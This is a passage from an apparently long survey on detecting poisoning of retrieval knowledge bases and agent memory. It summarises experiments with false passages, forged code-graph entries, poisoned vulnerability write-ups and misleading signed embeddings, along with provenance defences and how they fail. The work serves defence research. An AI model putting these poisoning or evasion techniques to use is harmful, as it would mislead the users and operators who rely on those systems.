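| 0 | 0.4% (0–1.3) | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% (25.0–47.6) | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% (40.1–66.5) | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% (51.5–92.0) | 15.2% | 62.9% |

More false text did more harm, but the "fooled" column overstates how often an attacker would get a chosen answer, because it includes cases where the model declined to answer. The share of answers that repeated the false detail is closer to an attack success rate. That share fell when all three passages were false, because the model declined more often.

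The row with no edits is a control, covering runs in which the program tried to edit the passages but found nothing it could change. An earlier version of the study had no such control, because a programming error made the program edit one passage even in the supposedly clean baseline. Fasolino withdrew several earlier conclusions, including a ranking of the three kinds of edit. The new table also has a weakness, which is that its rows cover different mixes of questions, because the number of passages the program could edit depended on what they contained. There were only 37 distinct questions in total.

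Two further controls help explain the harm. With no passages and an instruction to use its own knowledge, the model answered 83.7% of questions correctly, compared with 77.6% when it had clean passages. Given three true but irrelevant passages and the usual instruction to answer only from the supplied text, it declined every question, including those it could answer without passages. False text therefore did not have to override the model's own knowledge in this system. The second control also weakens the case for treating refusals as a sign of poisoning, since irrelevant passages caused even more refusals than false ones did.

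Yang, Ma and Du (2026) report the most recent of these tests, from October, in *RAGSTRESS*. They turned multiple-choice questions into short reference documents, each stating the correct answer, and had a language model write 12 corrupted versions of each document. In most conditions the retriever could reach only one kind of corrupted version, so the reader model never saw the correct document. The table gives the percentage of 700 questions that each model answered correctly.

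| Model | No retrieval | Clean documents | Plausible wrong answer (average) | Subtle contradiction | Moderate contradiction | Obvious contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 89.1 | 88.4 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 55.7 | 41.1 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 67.1 | 59.7 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 44.9 | 35.7 | 45.6 |
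| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 38.0 | 23.1 | 33.9 |

The models scored almost the same with clean documents but very differently with false ones. Higher accuracy without retrieval did not reliably make a model more resistant to false documents. Qwen3-32B scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 without retrieval, but 45 points lower when the documents contained a plausible wrong answer.

For four of the five models, moderate contradictions did more harm than obvious ones. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4, at 15 points, while severity made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.6. A detector tested only on obvious contradictions might therefore miss the most harmful ones. The finding is somewhat uncertain because the language model that wrote the corrupted documents also determined what counted as "moderate", and no humans checked its labels. "Contradiction" here means a conflict with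 the reader model's existing knowledge. Such a contradiction would raise a knowledge base's contradiction rate only if another document there gave the correct answer.

Yang and colleagues also let the retriever search all the versions together. About 79% of the retrieved text was then corrupted, but accuracy recovered to between 74.7% and 95.0%. The recovery partly shows the value of having a correct document available. But half of the corrupted versions contained only number errors or irrelevant filler and did not assert a wrong answer, so less than 79% of the retrieved text supported a wrong answer.

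### Code graphs and security write-ups

Some AI agents look up facts in a knowledge graph, a database of entries and the links between them. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) studied a graph of about 42 million entries describing a company's software. Agents search the graph with exact queries instead of ranking passages by similarity. In the main scenario, three false entries described a safety check that did not exist in the code.

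The experiment covered nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When asked only whether the code was protected against a certain attack, the models accepted the false safety check in all 269 completed trials, including six in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 added caveats.

The wording of the question had a large effect. When the researchers asked three of the models for a general security analysis instead, acceptance fell to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.9% for GPT-5-mini and 55.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The quality of the forgery also mattered, because the same three models never accepted entries with obviously suspicious names.

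In another scenario, the attacker changed the properties of an existing entry, whose record still correctly showed that it came from the company's normal import process. Three models accepted the false properties in 96.6% to 100% of trials, even when they could see the entry before and after the change. An earlier snapshot did help agents recognize newly created entries, which were missing from it. A provenance record therefore has to cover every change to an entry, not only its original source. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues suggest checking whether a change in the graph has a matching change in the code, but they did not test this. In their experiments, letting agents consult other tools reduced acceptance from 100% to between 0% and 25%, because the agents could then notice contradictions between sources.

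That defense requires a second source, which may not exist for a new subject. Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, studied agents that investigate software vulnerabilities using 8,651 write-ups by security researchers. They added one false write-up and recorded whether the agent's plan came to depend on the write-up's claim. In some tests they gave the write-up directly to the agent, and in others the agent had to retrieve it.

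In a comparison of several models, the agent had a false write-up and no correct one to compare it with. Claude models adopted the false claim in all five of their practice challenges, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did so in all nine of theirs. In other tests, agents rejected some of the false write-ups, for instance when the code they were examining contradicted the claim. Claude Opus 4.6 was then tested on false claims about 11 real vulnerabilities. It rejected the claims about three well-documented vulnerabilities but adopted seven of the eight about vulnerabilities that became public after its training data ended. It rejected the eighth, about the database software Redis, because it had enough information about the program. An earlier model had adopted that claim.

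Park and colleagues attribute this to what the agent can check. It can reject a claim that the available code disproves, and sometimes one that conflicts with its training. It has little basis for rejecting a claim about how outside software behaves while running. The explanation is plausible, but they sorted claims into these categories partly by whether the models had adopted them, so the results do not independently confirm it.

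Telling the agent to separate verified claims from unverified ones reduced adoption of false text from 100% to around zero in five challenges, where the agent could fall back on the source code. Retrieving several write-ups also helped, but only if a correct one existed. For a newly discovered vulnerability, the knowledge base may contain nothing that either supports or contradicts a false write-up. Shallow provenance may not identify it as false either, because the first honest report may also have shallow provenance.

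### Which indicators each attack should trigger

In the table below, "M" marks an entry measured at least in part, and "I" marks one inferred from the design of the attack. The drift column refers to embeddings because none of these experiments tracked trust scores over time. A false comment planted on a web page would probably leave traces like those of a single false passage. Success rates may differ for current models, since Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest models in these experiments, dates from February 2026, but the traces in the knowledge base should be the same.

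| Attack | Shallow provenance | Source convergence | Drift | Contradiction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable passages aimed at the retriever (Zhong and colleagues) | Likely (I) | No, they share no claim (I) | Yes, across many questions (I) | No (I) |
| Several false passages per question (Zou and colleagues) | Likely, unless a trusted insider adds them (I) | Yes; *GuardRAG* measured the similarity of poisoned passages but not their timing (M) | Only near the targeted question (I) | Rises if true passages exist (I) |
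| One false passage per question (Chang and colleagues) | Yes, if someone checks the claimed authority (I) | No (I) | Slight (I) | Rises if true passages exist (I) |
| The same poison in two databases (Pereira and colleagues) | Likely (I) | Unclear if clean text is also duplicated (I) | Only near the targeted question (I) | Rises if true passages exist (I) |
| False versions of existing documents (Yang and colleagues) | Only if the record covers edits (I) | No (I) | Slight (I) | Rises only if a true version remains (I) |
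| Edits made after retrieval (Fasolino) | No, the stored copy is unchanged (I) | No (I) | No (I) | No, unless the check covers the text sent to the model (I) |
| False entries in a code graph (Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues) | History exposed new entries but not edited ones (M) | No (I) | None, as the queries use no embeddings (I) | Agents noticed conflicts when they had a second source (M) |
| One false write-up on a poorly documented subject (Park and colleagues) | Yes, but also for honest early reports (I) | No (I) | Slight (I) | No, if nothing else covers the claim (I) |

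## Measurements of ordinary knowledge bases: how often the indicators appear without an attack

The refund example began with no contradictions, so the attack was easy to see. A real knowledge base will usually contain conflicting claims, copied text and passages of unknown origin before anyone attacks it. If 3,000 of its 100,000 claims already conflict with another claim, ten more conflicting claims will raise the contradiction rate by only 0.01 percentage points. An operator therefore needs to know the normal level of each indicator and how much it varies between subjects and from week to week. Researchers have measured some of these levels in public collections, mainly for contradictions and copying.

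### Contradictions in Wikipedia

The most careful estimate comes from *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025), which introduced CLAIRE, an AI agent that searches Wikipedia for evidence against a single fact and gives the fact an inconsistency score. The Stanford researchers drew 700 facts at random from a copy of the English Wikipedia dated November 1, 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed that 23 of those contradicted something else in the encyclopedia.

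That is 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. The percentage is a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions among the other 656 facts. Across the whole encyclopedia, the interval corresponds to between 37.6 million and 121.9 million contradictory facts.

Semnani and colleagues also collected 331 confirmed contradictions from articles that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important. In one, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gives Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, while Costa's own article gives a birth date that would make him 34. The contradictions were of these types:

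| Type of contradiction | Share |
|---|---|
| Numbers that differ by more than one unit | 31.7% |
| Numbers that differ by one unit | 23.0% |
| Logical conflict | 17.5% |
| Different definitions of a term | 10.6% |
| Dates, durations or order of events | 7.9% |
| Wrong person, organization or place | 6.0% |
| Different categories | 2.1% |
| Location | 1.2% |

More than half are disagreements about numbers, so a false refund limit would look like the most common kind of honest mistake.

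The rate also varied by subject, from 17.7% for history, 16.9% for everyday life and 14.3% for society and social sciences to 9.4% for technology and 5.6% for mathematics. These figures count potentially inconsistent claims before anyone confirmed them, so they are not comparable with the 3.3%. Each figure also probably rests on few cases. Still, the spread suggests that a single normal level for a whole knowledge base would be too low for some subjects and too high for others.

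Measuring the rate of contradictions without human reviewers would be difficult. On a test set of 478 facts, CLAIRE had an AUROC of 75.1%, the best of the automated systems compared. AUROC is the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen contradictory fact a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one, so guessing would score 50%. The systems often confused people who share a name. They also raised false alarms over rounded numbers, translated titles and facts that were true at different times.

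Test sets built from Wikipedia inherit its contradictions. Semnani and colleagues found conflicts with text elsewhere in Wikipedia in 4.0% of the examples in AmbigQA, a set of questions meant to have unique answers, and in 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking set. An experiment that treats such data as clean may therefore count some genuine contradictions as false alarms.

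Earlier researchers relied on warnings that Wikipedia's editors had added by hand. In *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) found about 1,200 articles tagged for inconsistent content in February 2024. They list 261 tags, verified 130 of them as valid, and wrote 253 test questions from these. In 36% of the questions, the conflict becomes clear only through reasoning, such as subtracting the deaths in a shipwreck from the number of people aboard. The tags cannot be used to calculate a contradiction rate, because editors tag only what they notice. Semnani and colleagues also found that editors had since resolved many of the tagged cases.

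### Conflicts in search results and company policies

Conflicts are more common in the results for a question than among individual facts, because one differing passage is enough to create a conflict. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) took questions that should have one factual answer and collected Google's top ten results for each in June 2024. About 25% of the questions drew at least two different answers, and 10% drew at least three. Only one person labeled each question, and agreement with an expert check of 50 examples was moderate (a kappa of 0.615, where 1 is perfect agreement). Researchers still use the 25% figure, including in *ConflictScore* (2026), although the web has changed considerably since 2024.

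Perhaps very few of these conflicts involve deliberate falsehood. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) examined search results for 458 queries and classified 297 as conflicting, including those with outdated information, differences of opinion or answers that complemented each other. Only five of the 297 involved misinformation. The queries were hand-picked and search engines try to demote misleading pages, so these proportions may not hold for other queries or for a company's own search tool.

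Companies also contradict themselves in documents they publish. *Privacy Washing* (2026) reports at least one confirmed contradiction in the privacy policies of 57 out of 142 companies, or 40%. This excludes 96 companies whose policies the automatic filters never sent to the review panel. If none of those had a contradiction, the share would be 24%. Both figures count companies, not claims, so neither can be used to estimate the contradiction rate in a company's knowledge base.

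### Copies and circular citation

In news, many apparently separate sources agree because they published the same text. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The copies formed 12,243 groups. Most groups had only two outlets, but 835 had at least six, which is as many sources as the false refund claim had. The real share is higher because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection, so it missed many articles' copies.

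The researchers labeled 150 of the linked pairs to find out why they matched. In 52 pairs, both outlets had run the same news-agency story. Another 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and 22 were other syndicated material. In 27 pairs the match was an error, usually caused by shared boilerplate such as a login page.

In ordinary journalism, articles can also rely on the same source without having similar wording. Metales and colleagues selected pairs of articles that had similar headlines but little text in common, and two of the researchers labeled the pairs separately. For 163 pairs, they agreed both that the articles described the same event and on whether the reporting was independent. In 63 of these, or 39%, both articles drew on the same source. The pairs were not a random sample of news, but they show that different wording is weak evidence of separate reporting.

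Convergence also rises during major events. Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Rewrite the News*, compared English articles from the Slovenian Press Agency with reports from 15 foreign agencies. They state that 52% of the Slovenian articles reused foreign text, although their count of matched articles (387 of 1,037) gives 37%. Most of the reuse involved paraphrasing or combining sentences. Reuse peaked when a national crisis or international politics dominated the news, so a monitor for sudden agreement would probably have raised alarms then.

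Outside news, the amount of duplication varies enormously:

- **Historical archives.** In *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, near-copies made up 0.225% of the data.
- **Two languages, one method.** *From Zero to Hero* (2026) reports that the same procedure removed 22.4% of documents from an Armenian collection and 0.9% from a Russian one gathered by the same crawler.
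- **General web crawls.** *FLUX* (2026) puts near-duplicates at about 34% of the content in two crawls.
- **Repeated crawls of the same sites.** In *RefinedGAW* (2026), 786 million documents from German academic websites contained only 111 million different texts.

These studies use different definitions and units, so only the Armenian and Russian figures are directly comparable. Much of the duplication may be irrelevant to poisoning. *CMASS* (2026) examined a web collection in which 19.68% of the shortest documents had an exact copy, compared with 0.32% of the longest. The most frequent copies were mostly boilerplate and failed page extractions. Removing such text before measuring duplication should lower the normal rate without excluding many factual claims.

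AI writing may be raising that level. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 5 million pages and estimated that 24% of crawlable web pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports AI text in 9.1% of 186,000 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025. Neither study measured how many of these texts rewrote an existing source or repeated each other's claims. One small test suggests that repetition is likely when the instructions are similar. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) asked a model for 100 documents about an invented company and gave it only a general overview. Over 40% of the documents very closely matched another in the set.

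In circular citation, an error gains apparent support as later writers copy it from one another. *Theory of citing* (2011) describes a check of 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and a paper whose title the book had misquoted. Of these, 34 (23%) contained the same mistake. In another case, two sociologists introduced three distortions into a quotation. Seven later papers cited them and used the quotation, and six of those repeated all three distortions. Dong and colleagues would count these shared errors as strong evidence of copying, but nobody in either case was trying to mislead readers.

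News can spread errors this way within hours. An interviewee in *Disseminating Research News in HCI* (2020) said that a single agency story could lead to 20 or 30 rewrites. Sometimes the original had only raised a possibility, and the rewrites filled the day's news with a false claim. These are individual cases, and no study appears to have measured how common circular citation is in a typical knowledge base.

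### How much content carries a record of origin

The best provenance measurements cover photographs. An open standard called C2PA lets a camera or editing program attach a signed record of an image's origin and edits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that using the standard is optional and that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the record.

IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), a monthly survey by a standards body for the news industry, examined 7,350 lead images from 477 publishers in November 2026. Only 0.54% had a signed C2PA record. Older metadata, which can name the photographer and copyright holder, was present in 9.9%, and 377 publishers had none that the survey could find. In July, 7.1% of images named their creator, according to IPTC's *Per-field breakdown*. A rule that treated the lack of a signed record as suspicious would have flagged more than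 99% of these images from established news sites.

Adoption has not steadily improved either. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) compares its September results with a 2018 survey by another organization. The share of images with a credit or copyright notice was 8% in 2018 and 7.7% in 2026, while the share with no metadata rose from 80% to 89.3%.

Even a valid signature may be weak evidence that content is accurate. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) lists 15 signed images from the July survey, four of them on IPTC's own site. OpenAI had signed six, more than any other organization. One of the 15 had changed after signing and another had an expired certificate. Systems also read different records. A March 2026 audit, summarized in IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), suggests that Instagram reads the older metadata but not C2PA, while LinkedIn does the opposite.

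Nobody seems to have done a comparable survey of text to measure how many verifiable steps back an ordinary passage can be traced, so there is no evidence-based cutoff for calling provenance shallow. Wikipedia does keep an edit history for its articles, and the news collection that Metales and colleagues used records each article's outlet, date and web address.

### Harmless causes of drift

Drift has the least evidence of the four, since no one appears to have published measurements of how embeddings move in a working knowledge base over time. One likely cause is new subject matter. If the retailer starts selling furniture, new passages about delivery and assembly will change what the retriever returns for refund questions. News events can have the same effect, as can a gradual change in who or what writes the text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of web pages with AI text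 has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

Web collections also change as pages appear and disappear. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) compares two crawls of seven national webs. The more addresses the two crawls shared, the more text they shared (correlation of 0.91). An operator could therefore use address turnover to estimate roughly how much text has changed for ordinary reasons.

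Replacing the embedding model causes a more abrupt change. An average computed with the old model is no longer a valid baseline, because the two models' numbers aren't comparable. Similarity checks also give different results. Metales and colleagues tested several embedding models on the same AI rewrites of news articles, setting each model's threshold to flag 5% of a set of comparison articles. One model caught 46% of the rewrites and another 75%.

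Changing how the system splits documents also gives every affected passage a new embedding, but no one has measured the size of this effect. The nearest evidence is about copying. When Metales and colleagues compared whole articles instead of the first 1,000 characters, the share with a near-copy rose only from 18.5% to 19.4%.

IPTC's monthly metadata scores are a rough substitute for a direct measurement of trust drift. They run from 0 to 100 and are higher when images include a creator, copyright holder, caption and credit in their metadata. Canadian publishers averaged 15.0 in September 2026, 6.6 in October and 11.8 in November. Each average covers only seven or eight publishers and at most 20 recent articles from each, so it can change a great deal by chance. Publishers also change how they process images. Over four surveys, IPTC found that nine publishers went from having no metadata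 to having some, and eighteen went from having some to having none. A system that based trust on metadata would have lowered its scores for those eighteen without any attack.

### Private company knowledge bases

Almost none of these levels are known for the private collections that companies search with RAG. Sun and colleagues note that researchers have no widely adopted dataset of internal company knowledge, so they generated about 500,000 documents for an invented company. They added the misfiled documents, near-copies and conflicting facts themselves, so the dataset cannot be used to estimate how common these problems are in real collections. The "enterprise" collection in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), where 24.03% of the data was duplicated, has the same limitation because it was also constructed for the test. Yang and colleagues designed their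 corrupted documents to imitate outdated values, typing errors and leftover versions, but did not measure how often these occur.

Sun and colleagues provide one real measurement, from their own company, Onyx. They calculated the average similarity between a document and its ten nearest neighbors, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. It was 0.83 for Onyx's documents and 0.69 for a collection from the open web. Company documents repeatedly cover the same products, customers and projects, so a similarity threshold chosen on web pages could flag many harmless ones. But the figure comes from a single software company at one moment and does not measure contradictions, provenance or change over time.

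Researchers could study public help centers as a partial substitute for internal knowledge bases, which also contain chat messages, emails and drafts that nobody edited for publication. *WixQA* (2025) includes 6,221 support articles from the website-building company Wix, and researchers could count contradictions and copies in them much as others have done for Wikipedia. About a third of the articles describe features that Wix did not support when it wrote them, and Wix updates these when it adds the feature. If it updates one article about a feature before another, the two will contradict each other until it updates the second.

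## Experiments on provenance as an indicator

Most text has no usable record of its history, but an operator can record how each new passage arrives. Customer tickets, web pages and staff edits come through different channels, and a system can give each channel a trust level without judging the content. Researchers have tried lowering the rank of passages from untrusted channels, limiting their influence on stored beliefs, refusing material without a valid signature, and grading every step in a claim's history. None of these experiments counted the verifiable steps back to an evidence root, so they test shallow provenance only indirectly.

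### False memories in a working agent

The most detailed experiment, in Karunanidhi's *Utility Under Attack*, uses Aegis, an open-source memory system for AI agents developed by Karunanidhi's company. The questions came from LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the evidence for each answer among about 50 past chat sessions. Aegis stored every exchange between user and assistant as a separate memory, about 250 for each question. It then retrieved the 15 highest-ranked memories and passed them to Claude Sonnet 5, which was told to abstain if the memories did not contain the answer.

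On a sample of 120 questions, the system's accuracy was 0.850. Karunanidhi then had a language model write three false exchanges for each question, 360 in total, or 1.2% of all the memories. Each one stated a wrong fact in ordinary language, for example that the user had 15 Spotify playlists when the real number was 20. They contained no instructions and reused words from the question, but Karunanidhi did not otherwise tune them to the retriever. With these exchanges in memory, accuracy fell to 0.300.

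The false memories made up 20% of the retrieved text, as expected if all three were usually among the 15 results. One of them ranked first for every question.

Karunanidhi reports accuracy instead of attack success rate because an attack that pushes out the true evidence would leave the memory useless even if its own answer were not accepted. Such an attack would have a low success rate.

### Why content screening found nothing

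Aegis checks every memory before storing it. It examines the format and length, looks for passwords and other secrets, and searches for known patterns of injected instructions. It also sends suspicious or untrusted items to a language model for a final judgment. In a separate test with Claude Haiku 4.5 in that last role, these checks caught 83.2% of the injected instructions in one collection and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences chosen to resemble attacks. (The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate of 1.5%, but this belongs to the version without the language model, which caught only 62%.)

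The same checks accepted all 360 false memories. They did refuse 109 of 124,462 genuine exchanges, which they mistook for leaked passwords.

A program can learn to recognize the form of an injected instruction, but a false statement has the same form as a true one. The sentence about 15 playlists differs from the correct version only in the number. To detect the error, the screening program would need a reliable record of how many playlists the user has, and if it had that record, the agent would not need the memory.

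A language model might reject a false statement about a capital city because it learned the right answer in training, but it has no such knowledge of a private fact like the retailer's refund limit. The program could compare the new memory with older ones, but it would then be using more than the text of one passage. The result of 0 in 360 comes from a single system and is statistically compatible with a detection rate of up to about 1%. The argument behind it applies to any screening program that reads one passage by itself.

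### How far trust can outweigh similarity

Because screening cannot identify the false memories, Aegis also relies on its ranking formula, which combines a memory's similarity to the question with the trust level of its channel. Leaving out three terms that cancel when two memories have the same values for them, the score of memory $m$ for question $q$ is

$$\text{score}(m) = w_s \, \mathrm{sim}(q, m) + w_t \, \tau(m)$$

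where $w_s$ is the weight on similarity, $w_t$ the weight on trust, and $\tau$ the trust level. Memories of the user's own conversations have a trust level of 0.7, and untrusted ones have a level of 0.

Suppose a true memory from the user's conversations has similarity $s_{\text{true}}$ and an untrusted false one has similarity $s_{\text{false}}$. The true memory ranks higher if

$$w_s \, s_{\text{true}} + 0.7 \, w_t > w_s \, s_{\text{false}}$$

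which rearranges to

$$s_{\text{false}} - s_{\text{true}} < \frac{0.7 \, w_t}{w_s}$$

The left side is the attacker's advantage in similarity, and the right side is the largest advantage that trust can outweigh. By default, Aegis used a trust weight of 0.15 and a similarity weight of 0.60, which gives a limit of 0.175. The false memories had a similarity advantage of 0.32 because they repeated the wording of the questions.

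As the formula predicts, the default setting hardly helped. A false memory still ranked first for 87% of the questions. The system answered only two more of the 120 questions correctly than with trust weighting off, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80).

Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45. This widened the margin to 0.544, well above the attacker's advantage. A false memory ranked first for only 2% of the questions, and accuracy rose to 0.475. The improvement was statistically significant, but accuracy was still almost half below its original level.

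### When the true answer is untrusted

In this first test, Aegis had labeled every false memory as untrusted and every genuine one as trusted. A real system would also receive plenty of accurate text through untrusted channels, so Karunanidhi ran two more tests.

In one experiment, Aegis stored 18.7% of the memories as untrusted even though they were harmless, and then added the same poison, so about 94% of the untrusted memories were genuine. In the other, there was no poison, but the memories containing the true answers were untrusted, as they might be if an agent had learned them from a web page.

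| Test | Trust weighting off | Default | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the poison is untrusted | 0.300 | 0.317 | 0.475 |
| Most untrusted memories are harmless | 0.317 | not run | 0.700 |
| True evidence is untrusted, no poison | 0.858 | not run | 0.042 |

The increase to 0.700 shows that trust weighting can help even when most untrusted text is harmless. However, none of the harmless untrusted memories in that test contained an answer, so removing them also removed distractions. Karunanidhi therefore treats 0.700 as an upper limit on the benefit.

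The fall to 0.042 shows the drawback of raising the trust weight. With trust weighting off, the system retrieved the true evidence for 99% of the questions, but with the raised weight it retrieved it for none. The reader model did explicitly abstain in 96% of its responses. An attacker could exploit this without writing anything false, by getting genuine information into the system through an untrusted channel so that the system would not retrieve it.

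The formula explains why the loss was so complete. With the raised weights, a trusted memory receives a bonus of 0.245, while a perfect similarity match adds only 0.45. A trusted memory with a similarity above about 0.46 therefore outranks every possible untrusted one. If a user's history contains 15 such memories, they fill all the available places.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works in these conditions, because any weight high enough to resist an attacker also excludes all untrusted text. However, at the raised weight, false memories still made up 8.8% of the retrieved text in the first test, while the share of harmless untrusted memories in the second test fell from 6.6% to zero. Text that imitates the question may therefore be retrieved even when ordinary untrusted text is not.

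The last two tests are opposite extremes, and nobody has measured where real systems fall between them. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be roughly proportional, so a system with untrusted evidence for 10% of its questions would lose about 10% of its answers. The attacker in these experiments made only one attempt per question and never adapted to the defense. A more determined attacker could probably increase the similarity advantage beyond 0.32.

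### Capping untrusted text

Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many of the retrieved places untrusted memories can occupy, instead of lowering their scores. An attacker could not exceed the limit by making memories more similar to the query, and genuine evidence from untrusted sources could still be retrieved. Karunanidhi has neither built nor tested this limit.

The existing results suggest that the cap would have to be strict. The false memories caused harm while filling about three of the 15 places, so a limit of three would have changed almost nothing. A limit of one would still admit a false passage, and Zou and colleagues found that one false passage among five changed the answers to about half of their questions. If the true evidence was also untrusted, it would have to compete with the false passages for that single place.

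Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tests a different kind of cap, which limits how much a report can change what an agent believes. The agent stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a project uses, and updates it with every new report. Each report has a reliability between 0 and 1, set to the lower of its channel's trust level and a score for how confident its wording sounds. Confident wording therefore can't raise a report's reliability above the trust level of its channel.

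The wording score alone would have been easy to exploit. When Singh wrote false reports in an authoritative style, they received an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged ones. Singh then simulated an attacker who sent up to 50 false reports through a channel with a trust level of 0.2, against four reports from trusted sources. With the channel limit in place, the attack never succeeded in 400 trials. A simple majority vote failed every time there were ten or more false reports.

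The large number of false reports did not help the attacker because each one made the agent less inclined to believe the false value. If a fact has only two possible values, a report with reliability $r$ multiplies the odds of the value it supports by $r/(1-r)$, which is one quarter at a reliability of 0.2. At 0.5, a report has no effect, and above that level each additional false report strengthens the agent's belief in the false value. This fits Singh's finding that the protection held up to a trust level of 0.5 and failed above about 0.55.

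The same arithmetic applies to honest reports, so a true correction from a distrusted channel would count as evidence against its own claim. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a trust level of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%, and to 21% in the noisiest set of cases. Ignoring such reports might do less harm.

Singh used simulated data and assigned the correct trust level to each channel by hand. The defense also depended on text keeping its original trust label. When poisoned text passed through a trusted tool and took on the tool's trust level, the attack succeeded every time. The attack's success rate returned to zero in a simulation where the text kept its original label, but Singh did not build a system that could track labels through real tools.

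*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that untrusted content can lose its provenance label even when an attack fails. In one test with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, saving summaries to memory laundered the untrusted content in 99.0% of cases, but the attack succeeded in only 8.3%, so measuring only attack success would have missed most of the laundering. Filtering the summaries by provenance failed because they no longer reflected their source's lack of authority. Louck's approach, which assigns a fixed label when the system writes the item, did better and reportedly blocked all 1,152 attempts to reproduce four published attacks.

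### Signatures at entry

A stricter policy admits only material with a valid digital signature from an approved publisher. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) traces this approach to software security, where sigstore lets users verify who signed a finished program. Another system, in-toto, also attaches a signed statement to each step that produced the program, so users can check the sequence of changes as well as the final result.

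Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, studied signed updates for devices that answer questions offline. Their system checks the signature, the order of versions, withdrawn keys, and whether enough editors approved any change to existing text. It rejected all 12 attacks on the structure of an update. It did worse on problems in the content, holding back one harmless addition and mishandling a poisoned one. In their earlier work, a poisoned update with a valid signature had passed every check.

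This limits what a signature could do for the retailer. Accepting only signed documents would keep out the three false refund passages in support tickets, but also any useful information in other tickets. The two wiki edits would still get in if they came from an employee whose account could sign them, or from an attacker who had stolen that employee's key.

#### Text that does not match its embedding

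Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also found that a signed passage can carry an embedding that does not match its text. Computing embeddings on a small device is slow (about 29 minutes for 950 passages in their earlier study), so publishers often send the embeddings along with the text. The signature covers both but does not prove that the embedding was computed from the text. Someone who controls the publishing process can therefore attach a misleading embedding to harmless-looking text so that the text is retrieved for questions it would not normally match.

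The device can recompute the embedding and compare it with the one it received. However, even untampered embeddings differ slightly between machines, and they differ much more if one machine uses less precise arithmetic to save time. The check must therefore allow differences up to some limit, and an attacker can alter the embedding within that limit.

With one embedding model, a tolerance of about 25 degrees was needed to allow for the less precise arithmetic. The correct passage typically ranked ahead of its closest competitor by only 5 to 7 degrees. In a test, the attacker used this tolerance to place the same unrelated note among the top three results for 94 of 100 answerable questions. The share of correct answers fell from 75% to 39%, mostly because the reader model refused to answer.

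A tolerance of about 2.6 degrees kept the note out of the results for 98% of the questions, and accuracy stayed at 74%. But this smaller tolerance would still let an attacker move a closely related passage to first place for 17% to 25% of questions, depending on the embedding model. For compressed embeddings, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis prevent this by having the device store the embedding it computes itself instead of the publisher's. On one database of 57,638 documents, this removed all 60 embeddings they had altered, all of which had passed the looser check. The method ensures that the embedding represents the text but doesn't check whether the text is true.

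### Grading every step in a claim's history

A signature usually identifies one party, but a claim may pass through several programs and people before it reaches the reader model. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) proposes grading each of them. The idea comes from the study of hadith, reports about the words and actions of the Prophet Muhammad. Muslim scholars recorded the *isnad*, the chain of people who had passed on each report, and developed a discipline called *rijal* to assess how reliable those people were.

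In Raja's version, a "narrator" can be a source, a program that extracts text, a particular version of a language model, or a human contributor. Each narrator is graded reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected. Grades are separate for each subject, because a model that is good at dates may be poor at physics, and a new version of a model must be graded again. The chain is normally rated no higher than its weakest step. If a step is missing from the record, the chain counts as weak no matter how reliable the other steps are.

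A second check looks for contradictions between the claim and the rest of the knowledge base. If the claim has a reliable chain, the system gives it to users when the check finds no contradictions and sends it to a human reviewer when it finds one. It withholds any claim with a rejected narrator, even if nothing contradicts it.

#### A test on 20,000 physics claims

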